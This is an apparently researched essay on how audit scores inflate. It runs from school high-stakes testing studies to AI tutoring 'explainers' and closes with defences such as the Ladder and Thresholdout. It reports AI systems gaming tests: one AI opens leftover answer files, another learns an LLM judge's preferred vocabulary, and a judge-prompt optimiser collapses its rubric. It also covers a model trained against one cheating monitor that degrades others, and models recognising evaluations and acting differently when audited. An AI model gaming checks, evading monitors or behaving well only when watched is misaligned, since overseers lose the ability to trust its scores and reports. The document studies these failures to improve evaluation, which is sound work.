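ARC, a set of visual puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019, had a much smaller test of 100 puzzles, which the organisers of the ARC competitions kept private. Each puzzle shows a few examples of an unfamiliar rule, which a program has to work out and apply. By 2024, the organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the private puzzles.

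For 10,000 versions fixed in advance and 10,000 test items, about the size of CIFAR-10's original test, the formula puts every score within 2.5 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence. With only 100 items, the margin is 25 points, and it could be wider if entrants adapted their programs to earlier scores. These margins are upper limits, and random guesses almost never solve an ARC puzzle, so the attack with random answer sheets would have achieved little. The number of scores is therefore evidence of a risk of overfitting, but not a measure of how much occurred. The organisers used a new set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, for their 2025 competition, so the old private set no longer decides the prize.

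### An old school test, given again

Schools are a closer precedent for explainers. Like explainers, teachers influence what their pupils learn, and in many American districts they have been under pressure to raise test scores.

In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (1991), Koretz, Linn and colleagues studied a large, poor urban district that had changed tests. Until 1986 its third-graders, aged eight or nine, took one commercial multiple-choice test. From 1987 they took another with a similar format. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 pupils in 36 schools.

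The scores are grade equivalents, in which a school year counts as ten months, so 4.3 is the score of a typical pupil three months into fourth grade. The median school's maths scores were as follows.

| Year | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 4.25 | not in use |
| 1987 | not in use | 3.7 |
| 1990 | 3.83 | 4.3 |

Official maths scores fell in 1987 and then recovered. But by 1990 pupils scored about four months below their predecessors on the old test, which teachers no longer prepared them for. The two tests also compared pupils with national samples from different years. After correcting for this, the researchers found that the median school scored about six months lower on the old test than on the new one. In five of the 36 schools, the gap was at least a year.

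The results in reading were less consistent. Scores on the old test had fallen by four months since 1986, but the median school did about equally well on both tests in 1990. Scores on the new reading test had barely risen since its introduction, so there was less gain that could have been inflated.

Pupils trying less hard on a test that didn't count seems unlikely to explain the gap. A few weeks after the official test, the researchers gave about 135 pupils a parallel form of the new test, with different questions in the same style. The median scores were within one month, or two percentile points, of the official results, although practice on the official test may have hidden a small effect of lower effort.

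Other pupils took a test that the researchers wrote to cover the same content in a different format, including open-ended questions. After allowing for the harder format, the researchers found that scores on this test were 15 percentile points lower than on the official test in maths and 7 points lower in reading.

The parallel form also explains much of the apparent conflict with machine learning. The rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests were close to parallel forms, because Recht and colleagues tried to reproduce the originals. Such a test can show that programs have adapted to particular photographs, but it misses most of what the original test missed. In the school district, too, a parallel form revealed almost none of the inflation, which showed up only on tests that sampled the subject differently.

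### Kentucky, Texas and Chicago

Later studies compared state tests with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples pupils across the country and has no consequences for their teachers. In the early 1990s Kentucky began to reward and penalise schools for their results on a new state test. State law required the test to follow NAEP's outline of each subject, so the two tests should have measured much the same things.

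*Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (Koretz, 2015) reports that after two years, Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores had risen by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test but not at all on NAEP. A real gain of that size would move an average pupil to about the 77th percentile. A 1998 study by Koretz and Sheila Barron found that after three years, maths gains were about four times as large on the state test as on NAEP. Kentucky's test relied mainly on written answers and practical tasks, so dropping multiple-choice questions does not by itself prevent score inflation.

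Texas wrote new questions for its state test every year and published the old ones. Pupils had to pass the test to graduate from high school, and the scores affected how the state judged teachers. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) found that fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations between 1994 and 1998, depending on the pupils' ethnic group. On the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the rise was 0.13 to 0.15, about the same as in the rest of the country.

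Fourth-grade maths scores in Texas improved faster than the national average on NAEP, so some of the learning was real. But even there, the gains were much larger on the state test. The gap between Black and white pupils also shrank on the state test, while on NAEP it was larger and growing slightly.

Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* objects that scores naturally rise faster on a test that matches a state's curriculum than on a general one. This is a fair point about Texas, where good teaching of the state curriculum may explain some of the difference in gains, but it is less convincing for Kentucky, where the law had tied the state test to NAEP.

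Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Schools that did well on one of these tests tended to do well on the others, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. But a school's average on the state tests barely predicted its averages on these three tests, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.21. For individual pupils, the correlations between state test scores and scores on the other tests were higher, between 0.42 and 0.53.

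The 20 schools were not a representative sample, and the researchers were reluctant to draw conclusions from them. But the result matters for explainers because an audit compares versions by average score, much as Texas compared schools. If some versions coach more than others, the averages could rank them wrongly, even though each learner's score is still some evidence of what that learner knows. The stable rankings in machine learning are therefore only partly reassuring.

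Chicago was the first large urban district to introduce a comprehensive accountability system, according to Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago*. Brian Jacob's 2005 study compared the city's high-stakes test with a lower-stakes one, and Koretz lists the study among those that found disparities like Kentucky's.

These studies found inflation two, three and four years after a new test or reward system began, but the inflation may have started before anyone checked. In the district that changed tests, much of the recovery in maths scores came between the first and second years.

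Teachers also had little chance to adapt to statistical noise, because they saw only a few annual results, each averaged over many pupils. So most of the inflation must have come from what teachers knew about the questions.

### What teachers could predict

Koretz distinguishes two ways of raising scores without a matching rise in understanding. In reallocation, teachers spend more time on topics that the test covers and less on other important topics. Pupils may learn the tested topics, but their scores overstate what they know of the whole subject. In coaching, teachers focus on details of the test unrelated to the subject, such as the usual wording of a question, so even the score on a single topic can mislead.

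Both depend on the test being predictable. One New York standard for eighth-graders covered percentage problems such as tax, discounts and simple interest. The state asked 12 questions on it in five years. Eleven of them gave a starting amount and a percentage. Pupils had to multiply the two and, in some questions, add the result to the starting amount or subtract it. A teacher could drill pupils to multiply, and then to add or subtract if they saw a word such as "total".

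A test for the loan explainer would have the same weakness if every question gave a sum, a rate and a number of years.

Kentucky teachers surveyed by Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) credited their schools' first score gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills (*Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*).

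### Lax security as a rival explanation

Phelps, in *Source of Lake Wobegon*, disputes this account and blames lax test security, including deliberate cheating by educators. The title alludes to the 1980s, when almost every American state reported above-average scores, like the fictional town where all the children are above average. Phelps says there is only thin evidence that high stakes inflate scores, and points out that the 1991 study does not identify the district or its tests. The Nonpartisan Education Review also criticizes studies of score inflation for not controlling for how schools administered the tests.

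The 1991 study is hard to check because Koretz and colleagues had promised the district confidentiality. Another district withdrew weeks before testing because it feared being identified. Teachers in the district studied felt strong pressure to raise scores but faced no formal penalties like those that states introduced later, so the study is evidence about the effects of pressure without official rewards and sanctions.

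The best evidence against Phelps's explanation comes from the parallel form, a test the researchers gave with new questions in the same style as the official ones. If teachers had leaked the official questions or altered answer sheets, pupils should have done noticeably worse on the parallel form, but they did about equally well. Practice could have hidden some cheating, and 135 pupils is a small sample, but cheating is unlikely to explain the 16-percentile-point gap between the official test and the old one.

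Cheating is harder to rule out in Texas, where teachers gave the state test to their own pupils and investigators had documented some cases. Keeping the questions secure stops leaks, but predictability needs a different solution, because teachers can still prepare pupils for a format they have seen every year.

### Why one test struggles to do two jobs

Making tests unpredictable is difficult because predictability helps test makers compare one year with the next. If every question is new, a higher average could mean that pupils have improved or that the questions are easier. Neal (2013) explains in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives* that test makers solve this by repeating some questions, often 20% or more, or by trying out questions on other pupils first. They prefer the repeated questions to resemble the whole test in miniature, which makes last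 year's paper very useful for coaching. They also tend to keep writing questions in styles that worked well in trials.

Neal therefore recommends two systems. A conventional test with no consequences would track what pupils know from year to year. Officials would judge teachers from pupils' rankings on a separate test, with no repeated questions and a less predictable format. This test would only have to rank pupils who took the same form, not show whether they had improved since last year.

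Neal would still reward teachers for results, while the audit-only proposal would not reward explainers for theirs. But developers would still use the audit scores for two purposes. They would check whether the tenth version is better than the first, which requires comparable tests. They would also decide which versions to keep, which gives them a reason to exploit whatever makes the tests comparable. Neal's argument suggests using separate tests for these two purposes as well.

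Neal uses the GRE to show when coaching does less harm. Applicants to graduate school spend time and money learning test-taking tricks, but if strong applicants learn them at least as easily as weak ones, the scores can still rank applicants correctly. Similarly, if a multiple-choice format raises the scores of every version of an explainer equally, developers can still pick the best version, although they will overestimate how much its learners understand.

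### Audit questions hidden inside the main test

Separate tests are expensive, and pupils may not take a test seriously if it has no consequences. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) proposes mixing audit questions into the main test instead. Some would cover important material that the test usually leaves out, and others would ask about familiar material in an unfamiliar way. If scores on the ordinary questions rise much faster than scores on the audit questions, some of the rise is probably inflation.

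Suppose the loan explainer's test has 25 ordinary questions and 5 audit questions. Learners who use the first version score 61% on the ordinary questions and 50% on the audit questions, and learners who use the last version score 75% and 54%. The initial 11-point gap may only mean that the audit questions are harder, but the gap grows to 21 points, so up to 10 of the 14 points gained on the ordinary questions may be inflation. This estimate is rough because there are only five audit questions, and a revision that happens to cover one of them could raise the audit score by as much as 20 points.

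Audit questions included in a test from the start provide a baseline from before any coaching, but their writers have to guess which patterns teachers will exploit, and teachers may come to recognise the questions. Writers who wait a few years can study old papers and test-preparation books to find out what teachers are coaching, but then nobody knows how large the gap between audit and ordinary questions would have been without coaching.

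Repeated questions do not solve this, because pupils may have practised them too. The usual method of comparing years would then count the effects of coaching as real improvement.

Audit questions introduced late can still show differences between schools. If the gap between scores on the regular and audit questions is widest in schools whose scores rose fastest, coaching is a likely cause. Koretz and Barron tried a version of this in Kentucky, comparing new questions with reused ones. In three of four maths comparisons, new questions were somewhat harder relative to reused ones in schools with larger gains. They found no such pattern in reading. The new questions resembled the old ones, so coaching may have raised scores on both, which would hide part of its effect.

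Purpose-written audit questions had mixed results in their first three trials, which used maths tests for three grades where researchers had already documented score inflation. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (2016) reports that the questions worked as expected in many comparisons. The gap between scores on ordinary and audit questions was related to school poverty and to whether a pupil had scored just below the proficiency mark the year before, both of which earlier research had linked to test preparation. But several comparisons found nothing, and the paper concludes that researchers need to learn more about how to design audit questions.

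Koretz and Béguin also point out a political obstacle. Everyone in a school system benefits from rising scores, while audit questions can only leave the gains unchanged or reduce them. They suggest an independent organisation may have to run the checks. A company that advertises its explainer's audit scores would have much the same incentive as a school system.

### How quickly an explainer's audit might wear out

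The machine-learning results suggest that an explainer will overfit only slowly to chance features of its audit. Picking from 30 sets of settings usually led to a loss of less than 2 percentage points, even on the small language tasks. A comprehension test with 30 questions is more vulnerable to this, but developers can check their results on it far less often than a machine-learning team can, because each check requires new learners.

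A predictable test format could become a problem much sooner with AI explainers than it did in schools. Teachers had to recognise the patterns in a test and then change how they taught their own classes. An explainer's developers might notice such patterns the first time they read the questions, and one change to the prompt would alter the lesson for every learner. The two to four years in the school studies could therefore correspond to a few weeks of development.

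On the other hand, the people under pressure to raise scores in schools were also the ones teaching, whereas an explainer's audit puts pressure only on its developers, who may be more careful than a school system with jobs and funding at stake. The test could therefore become unreliable much more slowly, though we can't estimate the size of this effect from the school results.

Testing the questions thoroughly before development begins would not be enough either. In *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, Ho and Polikoff (2025) endorse earlier work showing that evidence of a test's validity under low stakes does not by itself justify using the test for accountability.

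The trials of AI tutors described earlier mostly compared finished tutors, so they provide little evidence of how an audit score drifts as one team revises its tutor. To measure that drift, researchers could follow a team through a dozen versions, auditing each with new human learners and the same test. They would also give learners who used the first and last versions a parallel form of the test and a test in a different format, and withhold both sets of results from the team until the end. With these results, they could distinguish adaptation to particular questions from the kind of score inflation that Koretz and colleagues found in schools.

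## How an explainer is optimised against an audit it was never trained on

Teachers in high-stakes school systems knew what the test looked like and could change their lessons to suit it. An explainer can't adapt in the same way if its reward leaves out the comprehension test, because it never receives the score. But the people and programs that build the explainer do get the score, and what they do next can still make it better suited to the test.

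*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes three ways of optimising a language model system against a score. Developers can change the weights, select among outputs the system already produces, or rewrite the text it works from, such as its standing instructions. Keeping the audit out of the reward blocks the most direct way of optimising the weights against it. However, developers can still use audit scores to select outputs or rewrite the text, and the audit can still affect the weights indirectly.

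### Why whatever causes a pass survives

The behavioural selection model, by Alex Mallen of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains how this can happen without anyone intending it. As Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* summarises it, the model predicts which of an AI's "cognitive patterns", the pieces of processing that drive its behaviour, will remain once people use the system. It does this by tracing the consequences of the actions each pattern leads to. The patterns expected to remain are those whose actions help them survive into the finished system.

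A habit of the loan explainer, such as opening with a three-year example, affects the lesson, which affects learners' answers. Those answers determine the audit score, which affects whether the developers keep that version. This process selects for any habit that helps a version pass, whether the habit improves understanding or just makes the lesson resemble the test. Developers who look only at the score can't favour one kind of habit over the other, even if they sincerely want people to understand their debts.

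The audit has the most influence where the reward scores different versions equally. Suppose the process reward gives full marks to any accurate worked example, 30% of versions happen to use one that looks like the test questions, and those versions are twice as likely to pass the audit. If the developers build each new round only from versions that passed, and every version inherits its parent's example, the share with test-like examples rises to 46% after one audit, 63% after two and 77% after three.

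Mallen is mainly worried about AIs with goals of their own, which might seek reward or deployment for its own sake or as a step towards some long-term aim. But the model also covers what Mallen calls kludges, collections of narrower habits that happen to score well. All of these behave much alike while selection lasts. Today's explainers seem most likely to be kludges, which require no awareness of the audit.

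The model describes what selection favours, but not how far a dozen audits can move an explainer. Selection can also keep a habit only after it has arisen. Mallen acknowledges that the model leaves out changes that might come from an AI reflecting on its own aims.

### Choosing a version or a checkpoint

During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and later release the one they think is best. If they choose by comparing each checkpoint's audit score, their selection optimises the explainer against the audit. Developers can easily overlook this use of the audit because deciding when to stop training seems routine.

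Choosing the checkpoint with the best audit score favours lucky scores, but it also favours any habits that raise the score and that the explainer happened to pick up during training. Two checkpoints of the loan explainer might earn the same process reward, though only one ends each lesson by asking what someone owes after a few years. That checkpoint will tend to score higher on the audit.

Picking the highest-scoring output can improve quality when there are a few candidates but reduce it when there are many. Wahi illustrates this with an invented system with five possible outputs, each with a true quality between 0 and 1. The two highest scores go to poor outputs that together appear only 4% of the time. A random output has an average true quality of 0.31, and picking the highest-scoring of 8 raises this to 0.68. With 100 candidates, one of the poor outputs usually scores highest, and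 the average falls to 0.29, slightly worse than choosing at random.

A team that pays 400 adults for each audit is unlikely to test 100 checkpoints. One that uses simulated learners could easily do so.

### Revising the prompt

An explainer's prompt contains the standing instructions it receives before every lesson. After an audit, developers know the score and often which questions learners got wrong, and they can reword the prompt in response. The person or program that rewords the prompt is the optimiser, and the explainer's weights stay the same.

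*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports a case of this failure in automated document review. One AI flagged problem clauses and explained its decisions, and a judge model checked whether its explanations matched those of human reviewers. A second AI repeatedly rewrote the first AI's prompt and tested the result. One rewrite raised the judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% without making the first AI more precise at finding faulty clauses. The new prompt had made it use the vocabulary that the judge favoured. This process of rewriting and testing found the judge's preference even though nothing in the record of earlier rewrites had pointed to it.

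The figures come from single runs on small sets of cases. But repeating an unchanged test usually changed the result by at most one case, so chance is unlikely to explain a rise of 57 points. The rewriting program explicitly targeted the judge's score. An audit score is supposed to be only a check, but it becomes a target in practice if developers reword the prompt, rerun the audit and keep whichever wording scored better.

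Anyone can read a prompt, so some problems are easy to spot, such as a copied test question. The prompt's effects are harder to predict. For example, an instruction to finish by working out what the borrower owes after a few years looks like sound teaching advice, but it would also steer every lesson the loan explainer gives towards the most common type of question on the test.

Errors in the test do more damage once someone acts on them. In another of Wahi's cases, a data fault labelled an agreement acceptable although it lacked required tax clauses. The reviewing AI correctly flagged the omission and lost marks for it, so the rewriting program deleted the tax rules from the prompt. If the loan test's answer key gave the simple-interest figure by mistake, a team could easily change the part of its explainer that was right.

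Prompt revision can also bring real improvement. On Wahi's largest set, which had 100 cases, one round of revision raised the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 cases the program could see and by 10.5 points on the 19 it couldn't. Wahi takes this as evidence that the improvement was general, although the second gain is only two more passes.

Rewording a prompt may be no safer than retraining, though it seems a smaller intervention. In a second version of the five-output example, the scorer overrates a worthless output that the system already produces half the time. Even the restricted adjustment that stands in for prompting then cuts true quality from 0.31 to 0.04. Wahi therefore declines to rank the three ways of optimising by risk. If the loan explainer already tends to drill a procedure, and the test scores that highly, a single sentence of encouragement in the prompt may be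 enough to make its explanations worse.

### Editing the process reward after a failed audit

A more powerful response to a poor audit is to change the criteria for the process reward. The developers read the sub-scores, decide what was missing from the lessons and add it to the judge's checklist. Training then optimises for the new checklist over thousands of lessons. The reward is now partly based on the audit's findings, even though it never includes the audit score.

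Suppose the judge's checklist has ten items, one for each topic, and the test covers six of the topics. The explainer divides a 20-minute lesson in proportion to the marks available, so the four untested topics, including early repayment, get 8 minutes. After six disappointing audits, the developers have added six items, all on tested topics. The untested topics now account for 4 of the 16 marks and get 5 minutes. Each addition was a reasonable response to something learners didn't understand, but together they have shifted effort towards the tested topics, as researchers saw in schools.

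Penalties can have a similar effect. *Fitness-Seekers* predicts that developers who want a useful system will keep applying pressure until its faults stop showing. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* describes an imagined scenario in which developers penalise the misbehaviour they catch, which favours a version that avoids being caught. The remaining misbehaviour becomes harder to detect with each round, until developers observe none.

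That scenario is about a powerful AI with its own motives, but the ratchet doesn't depend on such motives. If the judge penalises the loan explainer for stating answers, training will favour any way of conveying them that the judge misses. Some tutors trained with a low penalty for telling answers gave them away in fragments.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* uses the term "Potemkin work" for work by systems that try to do well only where someone might check. Its examples come from safety research, where checking is difficult. An explainer's checklist and audit cover only part of what a borrower needs to know, so the rest of the lesson could get worse in the same way while every measured part improves.

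Developers may revise the judge as well as its checklist. In an early prototype, Wahi had a program improve the prompt of a judge that rated software from 1 to 5, keeping the wording whose ratings came closest to human ones. One candidate replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's answers became unreadable, so the testing software recorded a 3 for everything. Because most human ratings were near the middle, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the program chose this prompt. A process reward built on this judge would have given every output the same score, even though the judge's measured agreement with humans had slightly improved.

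### Audit material in the training data

Audit questions can end up in training data without anyone deciding to put them there. A company may log its audit lessons alongside ordinary conversations and later train on all of it. A published report may quote sample questions, which the maker of the underlying language model then gathers from the web. Or an engineer may paste some learners' wrong answers into a request for new training examples. Ordinary training on the leaked text then makes the explainer more likely to produce similar text.

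The loan explainer might then adopt £1,000 at 20% over three years as its standard example. Learners would take the test having just seen one of the answers.

Leaks inflate scores most when a system can use them directly. In some of Wahi's early runs, the AI could open files left over from previous tests, which contained the expected answers. It passed all 47 cases in a contract-analysis test, but 68.1% after Wahi removed the files and the AI's access to tools. Across six sets of cases, the runs with access all reached 100%, while clean runs ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%. A comprehension test offers some protection because the learner has to produce the answers, so the explainer can use leaked answers only by passing them on during the lesson.

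A leak also doesn't prove that the whole score is false. Anthropic flagged 11 problems that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had solved in unintended ways on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. When the company blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the model still solved 8 of them, and Anthropic corrected its published overall score only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

Routes can also combine. Wahi points out that a prompt can make a shortcut more common, selection can then amplify it, and training on the selected outputs can build it into the weights. After that training, removing the original line from the prompt may not remove the shortcut.

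### Spillover from training on a related measure

Training on one measure can damage another that nobody has consulted, which researchers call spillover. This can happen even if no information leaves the audit, because training on the process reward changes the explainer in ways that happen to disturb what the audit measures.

Suppose the audit records how sure learners are of each answer. The usual measure of how well a score separates two groups is AUROC. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is useless. A related measure, d′, is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by their standard deviation. If both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, then

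AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

Before training, learners are 80% sure of their right answers and 55% sure of their wrong ones on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points. That gives a d′ of 1.67 and an AUROC of 0.88. The process judge rewards a reassuring tone, so training makes the explainer sound more certain, and learners become 90% sure of right answers and 85% sure of wrong ones. The d′ falls to 0.33 and the AUROC to 0.59. The confidence ratings are now almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, even though nobody trained the explainer on them and test scores may not have changed.

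Aether Research, an AI safety group, looked for this effect in experiments on detectors of cheating, published in July 2026. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. They rewarded it for passing and subtracted a penalty if one chosen detector found the work suspicious. They did not use the other five detectors in training. In four of the six detectors, a weaker or a stronger language model read either the program alone or the program and the reasoning behind it. The other two were probes applied to a frozen copy of the original model.

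In one run where the reward included a weak monitor, the strong monitor that also read the reasoning became much worse at distinguishing cheating programs from honest ones. Its d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25, and its AUROC from 0.996 to 0.810. Given one program of each kind, it would have rated the honest one more suspicious about 1 time in 250 before training and about 1 time in 5 by the end. It still rated cheating programs as suspicious, but it had begun to rate honest ones as suspicious too. The weak monitors and the probes could no longer distinguish the two at all.

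The researchers picked this run as a case study, and the overall results were more mixed. Penalising work that a strong monitor flagged as suspicious made most of the other detectors better at separating cheating from honest work. Training against a probe appeared to weaken all the language-model monitors, and training against weak monitors appeared to weaken the probes, but the error bars were wide. Most detectors also got slightly worse in control runs with no penalty, probably because the model's work changed as it learned to cheat more.

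These results come from one small model in one environment, and the researchers advise against trusting any individual pairing. But they conclude that it is hard to predict which measures will degrade together, so developers who rely on a held-out measure need a positive reason to think it won't degrade during training.

Detectors often kept some ability to separate the two groups but gave cheating lower suspicion scores overall, so a threshold set before training would let more cheating through. Similarly, if a new habit raised the score of every version of the loan explainer by 10 points, a pass mark of 70% would start to let bad versions through.

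Spillover onto test scores may well be weaker than in these experiments. The detectors scored the model's own text, whereas a comprehension test measures how well a person answers unaided after reading such text. Confidence ratings seem more vulnerable to spillover, because an explainer's tone can change them directly.

Researchers are also trying to predict spillover. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) defines it as the change in one trait after someone brings out another, and compares several forecasts with the changes measured in three models after training. One possible forecast uses prompting alone. For example, before rewarding reassurance, the loan explainer's developers could tell the current version to sound as reassuring as possible and see how that affects learners' confidence.

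### When the explainer recognises an audit

A system that can tell when it is being audited might behave differently during the audit. Many current models can at least tell. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of conversations from tests and from real use, and asked them which was which. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three companies with closed models did best. Since the researchers asked directly, the results don't show how often a model would consider the question unprompted.

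Models may also recognise a test without saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the internal activity of six open models distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones, with AUROCs above 0.7 at the best point in each network. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts showed no sign that the model had recognised a test. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant rates of evaluation awareness and did not always put it into words. Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 5 describes openly stated awareness as significantly higher than in prior models. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

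However, recognising a test does not necessarily change a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that when reasoning models say they are being tested, it has little effect on what they do. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that the ability to recognise a test varied independently of the ability to act on that recognition.

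Most of this research concerns tests that the model takes itself. In an audit of an explainer, the learner takes the test, usually after the lesson, so the explainer can affect the score only by teaching differently, not by looking up answers or deliberately failing. It might be more patient and thorough in lessons that look like part of a study, and hurry through the rest. If audit learners averaged 75% and ordinary users would have averaged 65%, the audit score would be 10 points too high. New questions or more learners wouldn't reveal the error, because every lesson in the audit would have had the same special treatment.

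Developers' choices would favour an explainer that teaches well only during audits, without anyone noticing. By the logic of Mallen's model, it would pass as reliably as one that always teaches well, and may take less effort.

Simulated learners make an audit easier to recognise. In *TRACER* (2026), people saw one conversation with a real user and one with a simulated user, and had to tell them apart. They were right more than 98% of the time when a general-purpose language model played the user, but only 49.5% of the time when the model had been trained to imitate people. Politeness may be one giveaway. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users included phrases such as "please" or "thank you" in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for real users.

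Politeness alone is a weak clue that a user is simulated. If turns were independent, the politeness of ten turns from a typical simulated user would favour simulation by less than 3 to 1. But a model can combine many such clues. Audits with human learners provide fewer clues, but may still stand out if everyone asks about the same topic, nobody leaves early and nobody mentions a loan of their own.

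An explainer can also teach audit learners better than ordinary users without recognising the audit. If its reward training used polite, persistent simulated learners, an audit with similar learners repeats the conditions of that training. The explainer is unfamiliar with ordinary users who type three words and leave, so it may handle them badly.

### Methods that survive because they pass

Selection also happens between teams. A bank that needs an explainer may test products from ten suppliers and buy the one with the best audit score. The successful supplier grows, its engineers take their methods to other companies, and competitors copy what they can see of its lessons. This optimises explainers against the audit even if every team refuses to look at its own results during development, because buyers, managers and imitators only need to know who passed.

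The loan explainer may inherit faults that its developers never selected for. If they borrow a popular lesson structure, that structure may have become popular because it suited a widely used test.

Eicher also tested remedies in the simulation, described earlier, of models competing on test scores. Replacing questions to target common harmful beliefs did not help by itself, and average real value fell by 0.060. Making scores track real value more closely cut the share of harmful, high-scoring beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, but also lowered average test scores. When Eicher combined both changes with random variation between generations, that share fell by 8.7 points and real value rose by 0.122, with no significant loss in test scores. These results fit the expectation that new questions do little if they share the old ones' blind spots.

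Selecting methods by their test scores can also produce good methods. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems invent training methods to improve other models' results on several public safety tests at once. The best methods reduced the faults they targeted, such as deception and sycophancy. They also worked on a held-out test, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Having to do well on several tests at once may have helped.

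### Signs of indirect optimisation

These routes leave different traces. Auditors can look for them by comparing an early version of the explainer with a late one under several conditions. They should compare gains instead of raw scores, because a delayed test or an unfamiliar format is usually harder for everyone. Each trace can have an innocent cause.

| Where the late version does better | What probably happened | Routes most likely to cause it | Innocent explanation to rule out |
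|---|---|---|---|
| On the old form, but not on a fresh one from the same item bank | The explainer adapted to particular questions | Choice of version or checkpoint; leaked questions | The fresh form has less room for improvement, or the gap is chance |
| In the tested format only | Learners picked up a technique for that type of question | Prompt revision; copied methods | The other format also tests a skill the lesson never aimed to teach, such as writing |
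| On tested topics only | Lessons moved time away from everything else | Edits to the process reward | The tested topics were the weakest to begin with |
| Straight after the lesson, but not a week later | Learners remembered answers or cues without understanding them | Any route, if developers see only the immediate test | Ordinary forgetting, which should also appear in a comparison group |
| With audit learners, but not with ordinary users | The explainer recognised the audit, or had practised on similar learners | Audit recognition; training with simulated learners | Paid participants concentrate harder |
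| In test scores, while confidence ratings become less informative | Training changed the explainer's tone more than its teaching | Spillover from the process reward | The remaining mistakes are on questions that mislead everyone |
| Under all of these conditions | Learners probably understand more | None needed | All the tests share the same blind spot |

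## Ways to keep an audit informative, and what they cost

Most of the ways an explainer adapts to its audit begin when developers learn something, such as a score, a sub-score or the wording of a question. An auditor can slow this adaptation by telling developers less, changing the questions or withholding the test. Each method either costs money or deprives developers of information they could have used to improve the explainer.

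### Announcing only clear improvements

The defence against random answer sheets, which is to announce only scores that clearly beat the best so far, comes from a procedure that Blum and Hardt call the Ladder. The auditor chooses a margin, say 5 points, and treats each version as follows:

1. Score the version on the hidden form and tell nobody the result.
2. If the score beats the last announced score by more than 5 points, round it to the nearest multiple of 5 and announce it.
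3. Otherwise, announce the old score again.

The loan explainer's first version scores 61%, so the auditor announces 60%. The next two score 64% and 62%. Neither beats 60% by more than 5 points, so the auditor announces 60% both times, and the developers don't learn that the third version did worse than the second. If a later version scores 67%, the auditor announces 65%.

Over 12 looks, the developers could receive any of about 226 million sequences of announcements, compared with 101¹² if they saw every score to the nearest point. For a test with 1,000 items, having fewer possible sequences narrows the 95% margin around the next version's score from 17 points to 11. The drawback is that small gains go unannounced, so a team whose changes each add 2 points has to combine three of them before it hears anything.

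Blum and Hardt also describe a version of the Ladder that calculates its margin from the data, as one standard error of the difference between the new entry and the best one so far. With 200 learners per version, that is 2 points, so the auditor would have announced the second version's 64%. An equally good version would clear this margin by luck about 16% of the time. When Blum and Hardt applied the rule to 1,785 real entries in a Kaggle competition, the rankings hardly changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the result shows only that the rule does little harm in such cases.

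The protection weakens if several teams share a test. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the Ladder needs data roughly in proportion to the number of accounts, so if ten suppliers used one loan audit and shared their results, the test might need to be ten times as large. Reporting sub-scores also weakens the protection, although Allouah and Duchi offer a modified Ladder that works for a small, fixed number of them.

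### Answering from a form the developers already know

Dwork and colleagues proposed a different procedure, Thresholdout, which uses two forms. The developers may study the development form as much as they like, but only the auditor sees the hidden one. The auditor sets a threshold, say 5 points, and a budget of, say, three corrections. For each version, the auditor then does the following:

1. Add a little random noise to the threshold, and compare the version's scores on the two forms.
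2. If the gap is below the threshold, report the development score.
3. If the gap is above it, report the hidden score with some noise added, and deduct one correction from the budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

Suppose a version of the loan explainer scores 75% on the development form and 71% on the hidden one. The auditor reports 75%, and the developers learn only that the two forms roughly agree. If the next version scores 80% and 70%, the auditor reports something like 71% and has two corrections left. In a one-sided variant, the auditor corrects the development score only when it is too far above the hidden one, which suits an audit meant to catch inflated scores.

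Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on random data, where no program could do better than 50%. An analyst who used an ordinary hidden set both to choose 500 variables and to check the result reported an accuracy of over 63%. With Thresholdout and a threshold of 4 points, the reported accuracy was within about 4 points of the true accuracy.

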